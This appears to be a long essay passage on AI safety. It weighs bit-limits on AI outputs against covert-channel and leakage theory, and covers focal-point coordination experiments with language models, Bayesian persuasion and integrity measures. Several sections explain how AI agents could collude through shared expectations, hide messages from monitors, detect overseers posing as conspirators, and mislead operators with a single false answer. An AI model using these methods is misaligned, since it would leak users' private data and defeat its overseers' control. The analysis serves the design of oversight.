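Experiments can partly settle whether two AIs share enough to pick out the same fact. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 16 language models to name a city, a colour, a disease and nine other things, and put each question to each model 50 times. In one version, they told the model it would get a reward only if another model, answering separately, gave the same answer. Two copies of the same model then agreed 72% of the time, and two different models agreed 53% of the time. People who could earn a dollar for matching agreed 31% of the time.

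Some of this agreement happens by default, since copies of a model gave the same answer 58% of the time even when they didn't need to match. But the models also changed their answers to match. The number 1 made up about 6% of answers when any positive number would do, compared with 79% when the models needed to match. Telling a model that it was playing against an identical copy made little difference on average.

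Schroeder de Witt cites another set of experiments as evidence that shared expectations among language models are plausible. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026), Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues tested more than 20 models on multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. A mixed group of the stronger open models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. The models tended to favour options in the middle of a range, while people tended to favour options with some cultural meaning.

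More reasoning did not help. One model wrote increasingly elaborate justifications and then often picked the first option on the list, which is useless for coordination when each player sees the list in a different random order. But a simple instruction to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans brought the group up to human performance or above. The evidence therefore falls short of showing that models think alike in general. Which fact about a person is most damaging is partly a cultural question, and the models did badly on such questions until Aharon and colleagues gave them that instruction.

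Neither experiment involved a secret. In a real leak, the owner's interests would narrow the choice, because an insurer has more reason to expect news of an illness than a player has to expect any particular city. But the two sides would also need to agree on a code. An odd number of cents could mean that the customer is ill or that the customer is well, and the owner has to know which. If two different models agreed on the fact 53% of the time and, independently, on the code 53% of the time, they would agree on both only 28% of the time. Copies of one model, agreeing 72% of the time on each, would agree on both 52% of the time. These figures are a rough illustration, and a pair that dealt with each other repeatedly could do better by seeing which guesses worked. Even without practice, they would succeed too often for a customer to rely on their failing to coordinate.

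The customer can also use the common knowledge that helps the leakers. If copies of a model would all pick the illness, the customer can ask another copy which fact it would pick, then delete that fact from the file if the program doesn't need it. This wouldn't reveal whether a given bill contained a leak, but it might make a leak much less harmful.

Schroeder de Witt argues that agents trained together may also share conventions that outsiders can't guess. A cooperative task usually has many equally good solutions, just as a country can drive on the left or on the right. The agents' choice may depend on accidents such as the random numbers used to start training. An overseer who can't repeat the training can't predict that choice. Nobody can certify a trained agent as they might a conventional program, because nobody has written a complete specification of how it should behave.

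Such agents may also be able to hide their messages. Some published schemes for hiding data in ordinary text are undetectable to a monitor with limited computing power, and some don't require the two sides to share a secret key first. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges that none of them comes with a general guarantee against a monitor that alters messages. But the rewriting that Metere's monitor does may leave a code based on meaning intact. In the billing example, the customer could insist on whole-dollar bills, but the program could then encode its message in the dollar amount.

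### What the note keeps from the classic model

Schroeder de Witt mainly attacks one of the five assumptions that AI safety researchers borrowed, which is that harm grows with the number of bits. In this account, there is still a confidential file that existed before the program ran, and an accomplice outside. The accomplice may have to infer the code instead of knowing it from the start, but the program and the accomplice both work to get the message through.

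The argument therefore applies well to AI agents that handle private data and exchange messages with other agents. For example, a company's purchasing agent might negotiate with a supplier's agent while knowing the highest price its employer would pay. The argument applies less well to an oracle, because engineers who ask whether a reactor is safe are not the AI's accomplices, and the AI may have no confidential file to leak. Strategic confinement therefore doesn't explain how a false "yes" could harm the engineers, and experiments on whether AIs can steer people with short answers address a different danger.

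### Is this only data compression?

A sceptic could say that Schroeder de Witt's point is already familiar from data compression. Shared expectations work like a codebook that sender and receiver already have, and a good codebook makes messages shorter. Shannon's theory covers any code, so a one-bit limit already applies to the message about the illness.

Schroeder de Witt accepts all of this but is concerned with how the sender decides what to keep. Someone who compresses a photograph tries to keep what the viewer would miss most. The strategic program keeps whatever would hurt the customer most and discards the other 7,999 bits, without trying to preserve enough to reconstruct the file. A limit on bits restricts how much the program can keep, but not how harmful the kept part will be.

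This is a good reply to the charge of mere compression, but less of the idea is new than the name "strategic confinement problem" might suggest. Computer security researchers had already proposed weighing leaks by the harm they do. *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity* (2016) contrasts a leaked banking password with the leaked price of some metro tickets, and suggests judging a leak by how far it lets attackers damage the goal of the system. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges the related work on measures of leakage and claims a narrower contribution. In those measures, the analyst specifies in advance how valuable each piece of information is to the adversary, whereas strategic agents may choose which fact to send using expectations that the analyst doesn't share.

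The difference matters most when the analyst has overlooked something. An analyst who has listed the illness as worth $100,000 will see at once that a one-bit channel is dangerous. If the list contains only names, addresses and payments, the analyst may approve the channel without noticing that a program could infer the illness from payments to a clinic.

### Would better monitors keep up?

More capable AI could also help the defenders, since a better monitor can read messages more accurately, probe agents more skilfully and find more hidden channels. Schroeder de Witt thinks the two sides won't gain equally, because better defences mostly limit how much information gets through, while more capable agents can do more harm with whatever still does.

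Agents can get around several of the defenders' usual methods. They can disguise what they mean, which defeats a monitor that tries to interpret their messages. An overseer can pose as a fellow conspirator to see whether an agent will respond, but this stops working once agents can recognise impostors by authenticating messages, as people do with digital signatures. If the overseer cuts the channel's capacity, the agents can reserve what is left for the most important fact. The skills they need for this, such as planning, writing software and predicting what others will do, are the same ones that make them useful to their employers.

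Schroeder de Witt therefore recommends giving agents incentives not to cause harm and controlling what becomes common knowledge among them, but concedes that it is unclear what tools could control common knowledge. Designers should also limit the damage a message can do when it gets through. In the insurance example, a law that stopped insurers from using the diagnosis would help the customer however the insurer had found out. Watching for the effects of a leak, such as a sudden rise in the customer's premium, helps only if the effects appear early enough to prevent the harm.

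The reply about monitors is based on the kinds of skill each side gains, not on measurements of how the balance changes as models improve. It also leaves out a way for a more capable defender to close the channel in the note's own example. The leak is possible there because the customer can't check the bill exactly. Lampson suggested in 1973 that a trusted intermediary might calculate the bill automatically from the vendor's published rules. A trustworthy AI that could work out the correct price, even without the old program's code, would let the customer reject any bill that was a cent off.

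That works for a bill because there is one correct amount. The reruns that Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues use to catch the theft of model weights rely on the same principle. This approach would not work for a negotiation or a written report, where many outputs are equally acceptable and the choice among them can carry a bit.

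## The view that computer security already has better measures than bandwidth

Arguments for and against a limit on bits have mostly used bandwidth, the measure the Orange Book adopted in the 1980s. Computer security researchers were criticising that measure by the 1990s, and many now rate a leak by how much it helps someone who wants to exploit it. This suggests a third position, that AI safety researchers borrowed an outdated version of the field and could settle much of their dispute with newer tools. One of those tools is a proof that, under certain conditions, a yes/no answer can at most double what an accomplice expects to gain from a secret.

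### Short secrets and slow channels

Capacity is a long-run average, so it can be a poor guide to what happens to a short message. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, describe a channel without noise in which the first bit takes one tick of the clock, the second takes two, the third takes four, and so on. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the average rate is

n / (2ⁿ − 1) bits per tick,

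which shrinks towards zero as the message gets longer. The channel's capacity is therefore zero, but a sender can still get four bits through it perfectly in 15 ticks. A channel that carries 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards also has zero capacity. An engineer who followed the Orange Book's thresholds could have ignored both.

Bandwidth can be just as misleading for a steady channel. At the Orange Book's acceptable rate of one bit per second, a channel can leak a 128-bit key in about two minutes.

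Moskowitz and Kang therefore proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. It is based on the length of the message in bits, the time it takes to send, and its fidelity, meaning how much of it arrives intact. A system's designers decide which combinations they can tolerate, and tighten the rule if the secrets become more sensitive. For a ten-bit message, for example, they must decide whether it matters if the leak takes a second or a week.

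Suppose a company changes its 128-bit keys once a year and wants to be sure that no key leaks while it is still in use. The channel then has to be slower than 128 bits a year, which is about one bit every three days, or roughly 250,000 times slower than the Orange Book's acceptable rate. Even garbling 6% of the key doesn't protect it, because a thief whose copy has eight wrong bits in unknown places needs to try at most about 1.5 trillion corrections, which an ordinary computer can do.

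The usual way to slow a channel down is to add noise, and Moskowitz and Kang show how this can disrupt legitimate use. In their example, a database keeps copies at several levels of secrecy, and a low-level user can update a record only if everyone who holds a higher copy votes to accept the change. A Trojan horse at a higher level can signal a 1 by voting against and a 0 by voting in favour. To drown out the signal, the system can make the other users reject updates at random.

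If there are 13 other users and each rejects one update in ten, the channel's capacity falls from one bit per attempt to about 0.15. This noise also means that honest users need about five attempts, on average, to get an update through. But the Trojan horse can still leak a one-bit secret by voting the same way ten times. If it votes in favour, at least one update succeeds about 95% of the time, and if it votes against, none does.

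Carrara and Adams (2016), in *Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels*, distinguish two kinds of system. A continuous-source system is compromised only if a channel leaks fast enough for long enough, while a fixed-source system is compromised once a small, fixed amount gets out. They argue that Shannon capacity is a poor measure of the risk, especially for fixed-source systems, and that researchers should instead measure steganographic capacity, a concept from the study of hidden messages.

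Moskowitz had made a similar proposal in 2002, with LiWu Chang and Richard Newman, in *Capacity Is the Wrong Paradigm*. Despite its broad title, the paper is about steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking files such as photographs. A sender who fills a photograph with as much data as it can hold is likely to spoil the image and give the message away. Moskowitz, Chang and Newman proposed replacing capacity with "capability", which combines how much a method can carry with how hard it is to detect and how well the message survives tampering.

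These criticisms apply less to the low-bandwidth oracle than its name suggests. Armstrong and O'Rourke limit the length of each answer rather than how fast answers arrive, so their design already includes the first part of a small message criterion. Upload limits do set a rate, but they protect model weights, which are large enough for a rate limit to be useful. Neither design relies on a long-run average to protect something short. It is harder to determine how valuable a few bits are to the person who receives them.

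### Two leaks of about the same size

Researchers in quantitative information flow study programs that can't avoid leaking some information. A login screen, for instance, reveals whether a guessed password is correct. For years most of these researchers measured leaks with Shannon's mutual information, which is also used to define capacity. In 2009 Geoffrey Smith, a computer scientist at Florida International University, published a pair of programs that showed a flaw in this measure.

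Both programs read a secret number, here a random 128-bit key. The first prints the whole key if the key is divisible by eight, and otherwise prints 1. The second always prints only the last 17 bits of the key.

The first program's output reveals the entire key one time in eight. Someone who sees the second program's output still has to guess the other 111 bits, with a one in 2¹¹¹ chance of getting them right in one try. Yet the second program looks slightly worse by Shannon's measure, because it leaks 17 bits and the first leaks about 16.2.

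The two figures are so close because mutual information is an average. The first program reveals all 128 bits in an eighth of cases, which contributes 16 bits to the average, and almost nothing in the rest. This average can indicate how long a brute-force search will take, but a thief who gets only one try cares about the probability of having the right key.

Smith proposed measuring that probability directly. Before seeing any output, the thief's best guess at the key succeeds with probability 1/2¹²⁸. The first program raises this to about 1/2³, a factor of about 2¹²⁵, and the second raises it to 1/2¹¹¹, a factor of 2¹⁷. The leak in bits is the base-2 logarithm of this factor, so the first program leaks about 125 bits and the second leaks 17.

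For programs like these, which use no randomness and read a secret whose values are all equally likely, the factor is the number of different outputs they can produce. The second program has 2¹⁷ possible outputs, and the first has 2¹²⁵ + 1. So Smith's criticism of Shannon's measure does not apply to the count that AI safety researchers use for an answer list, log₂ n bits for n answers, because that count was already the right one for a thief who has one guess.

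### Gain functions

Few adversaries need to guess a whole secret in one try. Some would be satisfied with part of it or a good approximation, and some lose money when they guess wrong. In 2012 Smith, Mário Alvim, Kostas Chatzikokolakis and Catuscia Palamidessi introduced gain functions, which can describe any of these aims. A gain function is a table that lists the adversary's gain g(w, x) for each action w they could take and each possible value x of the secret.

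Before seeing any output, the adversary picks the action with the highest expected gain:

V₀ = max Σ p(x) g(w, x),

where p(x) is the probability that the secret is x, the sum runs over all the secrets, and the maximum is over the actions. After seeing an output y, the adversary can pick again with better information. The expected gain becomes

V₁ = Σ p(y) V(y), with V(y) = max Σ p(x|y) g(w, x),

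where p(x|y) is the probability of x once the adversary has seen y. The leakage, which they call g-leakage, is log₂ (V₁/V₀). If the table gives 1 for naming the secret exactly and 0 for anything else, this is Smith's measure again.

A medical test shows how much the table matters. In *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2014) consider a cancer that affects one person in 125. The test is positive for 90% of people who have the cancer and for 7% of those who don't. Even after a positive result, the chance of cancer is only about 9%. The test therefore leaks nothing to someone who only wants to guess right as often as possible, because they would guess "no cancer" whatever the result.

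Now suppose that the test and the patients stay the same, but correctly identifying a case of cancer is worth 124 times as much as correctly identifying its absence. Without the test, guessing cancer and guessing no cancer have the same expected gain. With the test, the expected gain is 1.83 times as high, a leakage of about 0.87 bits.

In the same way, a gain function can make one diagnosis worth more than the 7,999 other bits in a customer's file.

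### At most a factor of n

The 2012 paper also proved a result called the Miracle Theorem, because it holds for every gain function and every set of prior probabilities. If no gain is negative, an output with n possible values can multiply the adversary's expected gain by at most n, so one yes/no answer can at most double it.

The proof for n answers is short. Take any answer y, and let w be the best action for an adversary who sees it. The cases in which y appears contribute

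Σ p(x) p(y|x) g(w, x)

to the expected gain, where p(y|x) is the probability of getting the answer y when the secret is x. That probability is never more than 1, and no gain is negative, so the contribution is at most Σ p(x) g(w, x). This is what the adversary would expect from taking action w blindly, without seeing any answer, and by definition it is at most V₀. There are n answers, each contributing at most V₀, so V₁ is at most n × V₀.

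Noisy channels have a tighter limit, which is the sum, over all answers, of the highest probability with which any secret produces that answer. For the cancer test, the factor of 1.83 is 0.90 + 0.93. The same theorem gives the bound of M/2ⁿ on the chance of stealing a random n-bit secret through M permitted messages, since the thief starts with a chance of 1/2ⁿ.

The theorem covers all non-negative gain functions, including those the analyst has never thought of. This weakens the objection in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that such measures depend on values the analyst sets in advance, although the objection does hold for a calculation with a particular gain function. Alvim and colleagues want such a result because information that is harmless today may not stay harmless. For example, medical researchers may later link someone's favourite dish to a disease.

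The limit also covers facts that aren't in the file. Suppose an adversary knows that Alan Turing was two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman. A database of Lithuanian women's heights then reveals Turing's height, although it contains nothing about him. Alvim and colleagues proved that the leakage about any outside fact is at most the capacity of the channel, however the fact correlates with the secret. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) proves a related result for an adversary who tries to guess any attribute linked to the secret, again with non-negative gains. These results cover a program that works out an illness from payments to a clinic and reports it in one bit.

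A leak that multiplies an adversary's chance of success by a small factor can still do substantial harm. Alvim and colleagues give the example of 1,000 users who each have a random ten-bit password, and a program that reveals one user's password. This multiplies the adversary's chance of success by 1,024, whether the adversary wants all 1,000 passwords or any one of them. The chance of getting all of them rises from 1/2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 1/2⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is still hopeless, but the chance of getting any one rises from about 1 in 1,000 to certainty.

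They suggest looking at the difference V₁ − V₀ as well as the ratio, and counting a leak as significant, roughly, only if both are large. The ratio also compounds, so ten yes/no answers can multiply the expected gain by up to 1,024, and twenty by up to about a million.

### When mistakes are costly

The theorem is compatible with the claim that a single bit can do almost as much harm as a whole file, even though doubling a small expected gain doesn't sound catastrophic. The theorem excludes negative gains, but in many realistic cases an adversary holds back for fear of a mistake that would leave them worse off.

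Suppose one person in 1,000 has some trait, and an adversary has to decide whether to accuse a particular person of having it. A correct accusation gains 1, a false one loses 1, and saying nothing gains 0. Without any information, an accusation has an expected gain of

0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × (−1) = −0.998,

so the adversary stays silent and V₀ is 0. Now the adversary receives a truthful yes/no answer about the trait. On "yes" the adversary makes the accusation and gains 1, and on "no" stays silent. The expected gain is

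V₁ = 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.001.

The ratio V₁/V₀ is now 0.001 divided by 0, which is infinite or, strictly, undefined. One bit has broken the limit of two.

The proof fails at the step that compares acting on an answer with taking the same action blindly. When no gain is negative, acting blindly gains at least as much, because it includes every case in which the action was right, and the other cases do no harm. Here, acting blindly also includes the losses from 999 false accusations for every correct one. The answer "yes" removes those losses, and the theorem does not limit how much that is worth. *A Variational Characterization of H-Mutual Information and its Application to Computing H-Capacity* (2024) accordingly defines the ratio only for tables whose gains all have the same sign.

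The insurer in the strategic confinement example is in the same position. Even without a leak, it could harm every ill customer by refusing to insure anyone. It doesn't, because it would lose the premiums of all the healthy customers. The leaked bit lets it refuse only those who are ill. If refusing healthy customers cost the insurer nothing, it could do the same harm without the bit.

Subtraction still works where division fails. In the accusation example, V₁ − V₀ is 0.001. Adding 1 to every gain in the table makes them all non-negative and leaves this difference unchanged, although the ratio becomes 1.001. Alvim and colleagues also found a quick way to calculate the largest possible difference over all gain functions, provided the analyst knows the prior probabilities and how widely the gains can vary. For a trait held by a proportion p of people, a truthful yes/no answer about it can raise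 the expected gain by at most

2p(1 − p) × s,

where s is the largest amount by which the gain from any one action can change depending on whether the person has the trait. An accusation gains 1 or loses 1, so s is 2 and the limit is about 0.004.

The harm one bit can do has a limit, but that limit depends on the stakes, and shortening the answer doesn't lower them. If a correct accusation did a million times as much good, and a false one did a million times as much harm, the difference between them would be a million times larger, but the message would still be one bit.

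These are also averages over everyone the adversary might accuse. The answer makes the adversary certain to accuse the one person in 1,000 who has the trait, who would otherwise be safe. Schroeder de Witt is concerned with the worst case, so the relevant figure is that person's loss, which an average gain of 0.001 barely reflects.

When mistakes hurt the adversary, noise in the channel can also protect people. Suppose noise flips one answer in 500. The channel's capacity is still about 0.98 bits per use, but a "yes" is right only about a third of the time, because false alarms about the 999 people without the trait outnumber the real cases. The adversary does better to stay silent, so the answer is worth nothing. If the sender can repeat the answer, however, two "yes" signals in a row are right about 99.6% of the time. Capacity barely reflects this difference, but the small message criterion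 does because it depends on both fidelity and the number of signals the sender has time for.

An adversary's attitude to risk can break the limit even when no gain is negative. The theorem assumes that the adversary compares actions by their ordinary average gain. *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow* (2024) derives a different limit for adversaries who average in other ways, and for some of them it is higher. For example, a cautious adversary might average the square roots of the gains and then square the result. A bet that pays $1 for calling a coin correctly is worth 25 cents to this adversary, because (½ × √1)² = ¼. Learning how the coin landed raises the bet's value to $1, so one bit multiplies it by four.

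### Channels that let influence in

These measures all concern leaked secrets, but people who question an oracle AI also worry about what its answers might make them do. Computer security has a separate kind of rule for this, an integrity policy, which keeps untrusted input from influencing trusted processes.

The best-known early version is a model that Kenneth Biba of the MITRE Corporation published in 1977. It reverses the military rules for secrecy, under which a program with a low clearance may not read secret files. Under Biba's strict policy, a program with a high level of integrity may not read data from a lower level, because the data might be wrong or malicious, and a program at a lower level may not write to a higher one.

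In the 1993 US guide to covert channels, Gligor wrote that they are relevant to any policy, for secrecy or integrity, that sets boundaries on the flow of information. The guide's example is an accounts department whose software prints signed cheques. The software runs at a high level of integrity, but nobody has verified all of its code, and it contains a Trojan horse. The policy allows the Trojan horse to send a message to a program at a lower level, and this message starts a covert channel in the other direction. An untrusted user at the lower level can then use the channel to tell the software whom to pay.

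The Trojan horse here receives bits, whereas in the classic case it sends them, so the bits can act as commands. If the Trojan horse already contains a payee's name and an amount, a single bit can make it print the cheque. Even at the Orange Book's acceptable rate of one bit per second, an outsider could trigger 86,400 payments a day, and the size of each payment would have almost nothing to do with the channel's speed.

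An oracle's influence on its operators looks like an integrity problem of this sort. The AI is the untrusted source, and the policy has to protect the operators and the equipment they control. But Biba's strict rule would forbid the operators from reading the AI's answers, which would amount to the total isolation that Lampson dismissed as impractical.

Biba also described a less strict policy, usually called the low-water mark, which fits an oracle better. A process may read untrusted data, but its integrity then drops to the level of that data. Under this policy, an engineer who had asked an AI whether a reactor was safe could no longer authorise the start-up alone. Someone who hadn't seen the answer would have to approve the start-up on other evidence.

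Another option comes from commerce, where firms have to take orders and invoices from strangers. In 1987 David Clark and David Wilson proposed letting untrusted data into a trusted system only through certified procedures, which either convert it into a valid entry or reject it. For an oracle, the procedure would be an independent check of the answer. This works well when checking an answer is easier than finding one, as with the factors of a large number, but badly when the operators are asking because they can't find out for themselves.

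However, the guide's example does not fully match this case. The accounts software contains a Trojan horse built to look for and decode the outsider's instructions, whereas the engineers are not the AI's accomplices. The oracle's answer is also not covert, because the engineers asked for it and intend to let it influence them. An analyst looking for covert channels would have no reason to flag it, since it is an authorised input, even if it may be false.

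### Measuring influence

Michael Clarkson and Fred Schneider tried to put numbers on integrity in *Quantification of Integrity* (2010). One of their measures, contamination, is the counterpart of leakage. It is the amount of information that flows from untrusted inputs into trusted outputs:

contamination = I(untrusted input; trusted output | trusted input),

where I is mutual information, as in Shannon's definition of capacity, calculated with the trusted input already known. Another measure, suppression, has no counterpart in secrecy. It is the amount of information about the correct output that is missing from the actual one:

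suppression = H(correct output | actual output),

where H is the entropy that remains in the correct output for someone who knows the actual one.

The reactor example can test these measures. Suppose the reactor is safe to start on half of all days, and the engineers know nothing more about any particular day and do whatever the AI advises. One AI always tells the truth, another always says the opposite, and a third chooses its answer by tossing a coin.

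| The AI's answers | Contamination | Suppression | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always true | 1 bit | 0 bits | none |
| Always the opposite of the truth | 1 bit | 0 bits | all |
| Coin toss | 1 bit | 1 bit | half |

Contamination measures how much control the AI has, which a yes/no answer limits to one bit per question. It is the same in all three cases because the engineers always follow the AI's answers, whether or not the AI is honest. Suppression distinguishes the coin toss from the truth, but it gives the consistent liar a perfect score. Reversing every answer loses no information, since a reader who knows about the reversal can undo it. The engineers don't know about it, so they make the wrong decision every time.

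A measure that Clarkson and Schneider had developed with Andrew Myers in 2005 deals with this better. They designed it for attackers who watch a program's output and may draw false conclusions from it. Instead of asking how much uncertainty the output removes, they ask how much more accurate the attacker's beliefs become. In the simplest case, where the fact in question is already settled, the measure is

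Q = log₂ (b₁ / b₀),

where b₀ is the probability the observer gave to the truth before seeing the output, and b₁ the probability afterwards. If the observer moves away from the truth, Q is negative, and the output has misinformed them.

Suppose the reactor is unsafe, the engineers think the odds are even, and the AI's false "yes" makes them 99% sure that it is safe. The probability they give to the truth falls from 50% to 1%, so Q is log₂ 0.02, or about −5.6 bits. The answer has misinformed them by more than five bits, although a true answer of the same length could have improved their beliefs by at most one. If they had become 99.9% sure, Q would have been about −9 bits.

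The size of the error depends on how much the engineers trust the AI, and the length of its answer doesn't determine that trust. To calculate Q in advance, an analyst would have to know whether the reactor was safe and predict how much the engineers would believe the reply.

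## What changes when the reader is not the AI's accomplice

In the classic model of a covert channel, the receiver is an accomplice who wants the secret, knows the code, and can use whatever arrives, so there is no question of whether the receiver will believe the message. None of this is true of engineers who ask an oracle AI whether a reactor is safe to start. The three views of the analogy first disagree over this difference. Without an accomplice, a hidden message does much less harm, but the AI can still do harm through its visible answer.

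### What an accomplice contributes

An accomplice's most obvious contribution is a shared code. Gligor describes two programs that take turns on one processor and have agreed on a series of moments. At each moment, the sender runs to signal a 1 or stays idle to signal a 0. The receiver can't run while the sender is running, so it can tell whether the sender ran. Anyone who doesn't know the schedule sees only that the processor is sometimes busy.

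Suppose an oracle AI spells out a hidden message through its choice of "yes" and "no", and a reader thinks "yes" is as likely to stand for 0 as for 1. Each answer then leaves the reader's beliefs about the message unchanged, even though the channel has a capacity of one bit per answer. The one-time pad, a cipher that nobody can break without the key, relies on the same effect.

An accomplice also has to pay attention, sometimes for hours. Proctor and Neumann (1992), in *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, consider a channel that delivers one signal about every 17 minutes, with a quarter of the signals wrong. To be 99% sure of the answer to a single yes/no question, a spy must collect it repeatedly for about five hours. Often a second Trojan horse collects the signals and rebuilds the secret for the spy. An engineer who reads an oracle's answer once does not collect repeated signals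 or rebuild a secret from them.

Finally, the accomplice is willing to use the message. The insurer in the billing example wants to know who is ill. An honest clerk who somehow decoded the same bill would more likely report the program than cancel the customer's policy.

A limit on bits works better when the reader is not the AI's accomplice, because the AI then has to win the reader over in words that an unprepared person can understand. A bribe needs an offer and terms, and a threat must include what will happen and to whom, so neither can be conveyed by a "yes" alone. The trick that let a program report an illness in one bit also stops working, because it depended on an owner who was already looking for that fact.

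The protection lasts only while no reader knows the code. If the engineers paste the oracle's answers into another AI system, or publish them where a copy of the oracle will read them, that reader may share many of the oracle's tendencies and so be able to decode them.

Even if every reader is honest, the AI can give a false answer, which covert channel analysis does not count as a leak. Lampson left bad work out of the confinement problem, seeing no general technical remedy for it short of certifying the program. He noted that the customer at least has the wrong outputs as evidence. That evidence is more helpful with a faulty payroll program than with bad advice about a reactor, where it may come in the form of an accident.

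### People who must be trusted anyway

The 1993 US guide to covert channels leaves out channels that only a system's administrators or operators could exploit, using privileged software. Gligor calls these channels an irrelevant threat, because administrators and operators "must be trusted anyway" and could usually disclose secrets by more effective methods. For example, an administrator might be able to copy a classified file onto a tape instead of leaking it through the timing of page faults.

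Proctor and Neumann reason in the same way about ordinary users. Someone with a high clearance can read the secret files directly, so an installation where everyone is cleared for everything can ignore its covert channels. They allow this even though they generally want designers to eliminate covert channels completely, and doubt that a slow leak is often a good reason to tolerate one.

Excluding administrators makes sense for protecting secrets, because they are trusted not to betray the system. But an oracle's operators also have to judge its advice correctly, and loyalty doesn't help them do that. A perfectly loyal engineer with the authority to start a reactor would be the most useful reader for a hostile oracle, because a loyal engineer acts on advice that seems good. The guide was never meant to cover bad advice, so a team that applied its method to an oracle would start by excluding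 the people it should worry about most.

### Why the factor of n does not carry over

The theorem that n possible answers can multiply an adversary's expected gain by at most n does not remove the need to model the reader. It bounds the adversary's expected gain, which is not the same as the harm an oracle's reader does, so a yes/no answer could still more than double that harm.

Alvim and colleagues use V₀, what the adversary would gain from its best blind guess, as their baseline. That is the natural comparison for an accomplice, who will guess as well as possible even without a message. An honest reader without a message does something else, such as leaving the reactor off.

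To see where the proof breaks, let h(a, x) be the harm done by action a when the true state of affairs is x, and suppose that harm is never negative. If a reader responds to answer y with action a(y), the expected harm is

H₁ = Σ p(x) p(y|x) h(a(y), x),

summed over all answers and states. As in the original proof, p(y|x) is at most 1, so each answer contributes at most the harm of taking a(y) blindly. The proof then uses the fact that no blind action beats the adversary's best one. For an honest reader, the baseline is instead

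H₀ = Σ p(x) h(a₀, x),

where a₀ is whatever the reader would have done unprompted. Nobody chose a₀ to be as harmful as possible, so the harm of a(y) can exceed it by any amount. If H₀ is zero, then n × H₀ is zero too, while H₁ may be enormous.

This is a deduction from the definitions. It differs from the theorem's known exception for adversaries who lose by guessing wrong, which requires negative gains. Here every harm is zero or more, and the theorem doesn't apply because the person who acts is not trying to do harm.

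Suppose a reactor is unsafe to start on one day in ten, and starting it on an unsafe day causes an accident that costs $1 billion. A saboteur in the control room would start it every day, for an expected harm of $100 million a day. The AI's answers can't increase that harm, because starting the reactor on a safe day does no damage and has no downside for the saboteur. The leakage to the saboteur is log₂ (100/100), or zero bits.

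Without the AI's advice, honest engineers in the same room would leave the reactor off and do no harm. If the AI says "safe" every day and they believe it, they start the reactor every day, and the expected harm rises from zero to $100 million a day. Because the AI always gives the same answer, it conveys no information about the reactor in Shannon's sense either. Two measures of leakage are therefore zero, even though the answer causes all of the harm.

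Part of the theorem still holds for an honest reader, who can't do more harm than a saboteur with the same powers who sees the same answers. H₁ is therefore at most n times the harm the saboteur could expect to do without seeing the answers. Designers can lower this limit by giving the people who question an oracle less power to act alone. But the limit depends mostly on the reader's access, and only slightly on the number of answers.

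### Persuading a judge who reasons perfectly

The engineers in this example believed whatever the AI said, but more careful readers might not be safe either. Economists have found that a self-interested sender can have a surprisingly large influence even on a receiver who makes no mistakes.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor and a judge in a setting where 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and so convicts whenever guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants convictions regardless of guilt. He chooses the investigation, including which tests to order and which witnesses to call, but must by law report the result fully and honestly. The judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

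With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With an investigation that always finds the truth, the judge convicts 30% of defendants. But the prosecutor can do better with an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and three-sevenths of the innocent ones, and "innocent" for the rest.

Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent. The investigation reports "guilty" for all 30 of the guilty and for 30 of the innocent. A defendant reported as guilty therefore has exactly a 50% chance of being guilty, which is just enough to convict, so the judge convicts all 60. The investigation raises the conviction rate from 0 to 60%, although the judge knows that only 30% of defendants are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

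The only thing that restrains the prosecutor is that the judge's beliefs have to average out to the truth. Here the judge is 50% sure of guilt in 60% of cases and 0% sure in the other 40%, which averages 30%. More generally, if a proportion p of cases justify an action and the receiver must be at least t sure before taking it, the sender can bring it about in at most

p / t

of cases, because a share t of those cases must be genuine and there are only p genuine cases to go round.

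An investigation that always finds the truth gives the judge about 0.88 bits per defendant, on average. The version the prosecutor prefers gives only about 0.28 bits but produces twice as many convictions. Limiting the information that reaches the judge would not have been a defence, because the prosecutor had already reduced it.

Under a stricter standard of proof, with the judge having to be 90% sure to convict, the prosecutor could get at most 0.3/0.9, or a third, of the defendants convicted, slightly more than the 30% who are guilty.

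By the judge's own standard, the report in this example does no harm. It changes the judge's 30 mistakes in 100 cases from freeing the guilty to convicting the innocent. A reader who fully understands how a sender chooses its messages can't be made worse off by them, because the reader can always ignore them. But the report does harm the 30 innocent people who are convicted. So persuading such a reader mainly harms people whose interests the reader undervalues. To do more harm than that, the sender needs a reader who is mistaken about the sender.

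### How many messages a persuader needs

The prosecutor needed only two messages because the judge had only two possible actions. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that a sender can always do as well as possible with messages that each recommend an action, which the receiver then follows. Suppose a sender uses a thousand different reports, and 600 of them lead the judge to convict. The sender can replace all 600 with the word "convict". If convicting was the judge's best choice after each of those reports, it is still the best choice when the judge knows only that one of them would have been sent. To persuade as well as possible, the sender therefore never needs more messages than the receiver has actions.

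According to this theory, one bit is enough to steer someone deciding whether to start a reactor, because the decision has only two options. If the reader were an ideal reasoner, letting the AI write an essay would give it no advantage over answering "yes" or "no". Real readers aren't ideal reasoners, and an essay may well sway them in ways the theory leaves out.

When the reader has more options, a short answer list does restrict a persuader. In *Persuasion with Coarse Communication*, Aybas and Turkel (2019) limit the sender to k messages fixed in advance, as a bank fixes the grades its loan officers may award. The limit has no effect once k reaches the number of actions or the number of possible states, whichever is smaller. A shorter list lowers the sender's payoff, but the loss shrinks quickly as the list grows. One more message can raise the payoff by at most 2/(k − 1) times the payoff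 from k messages.

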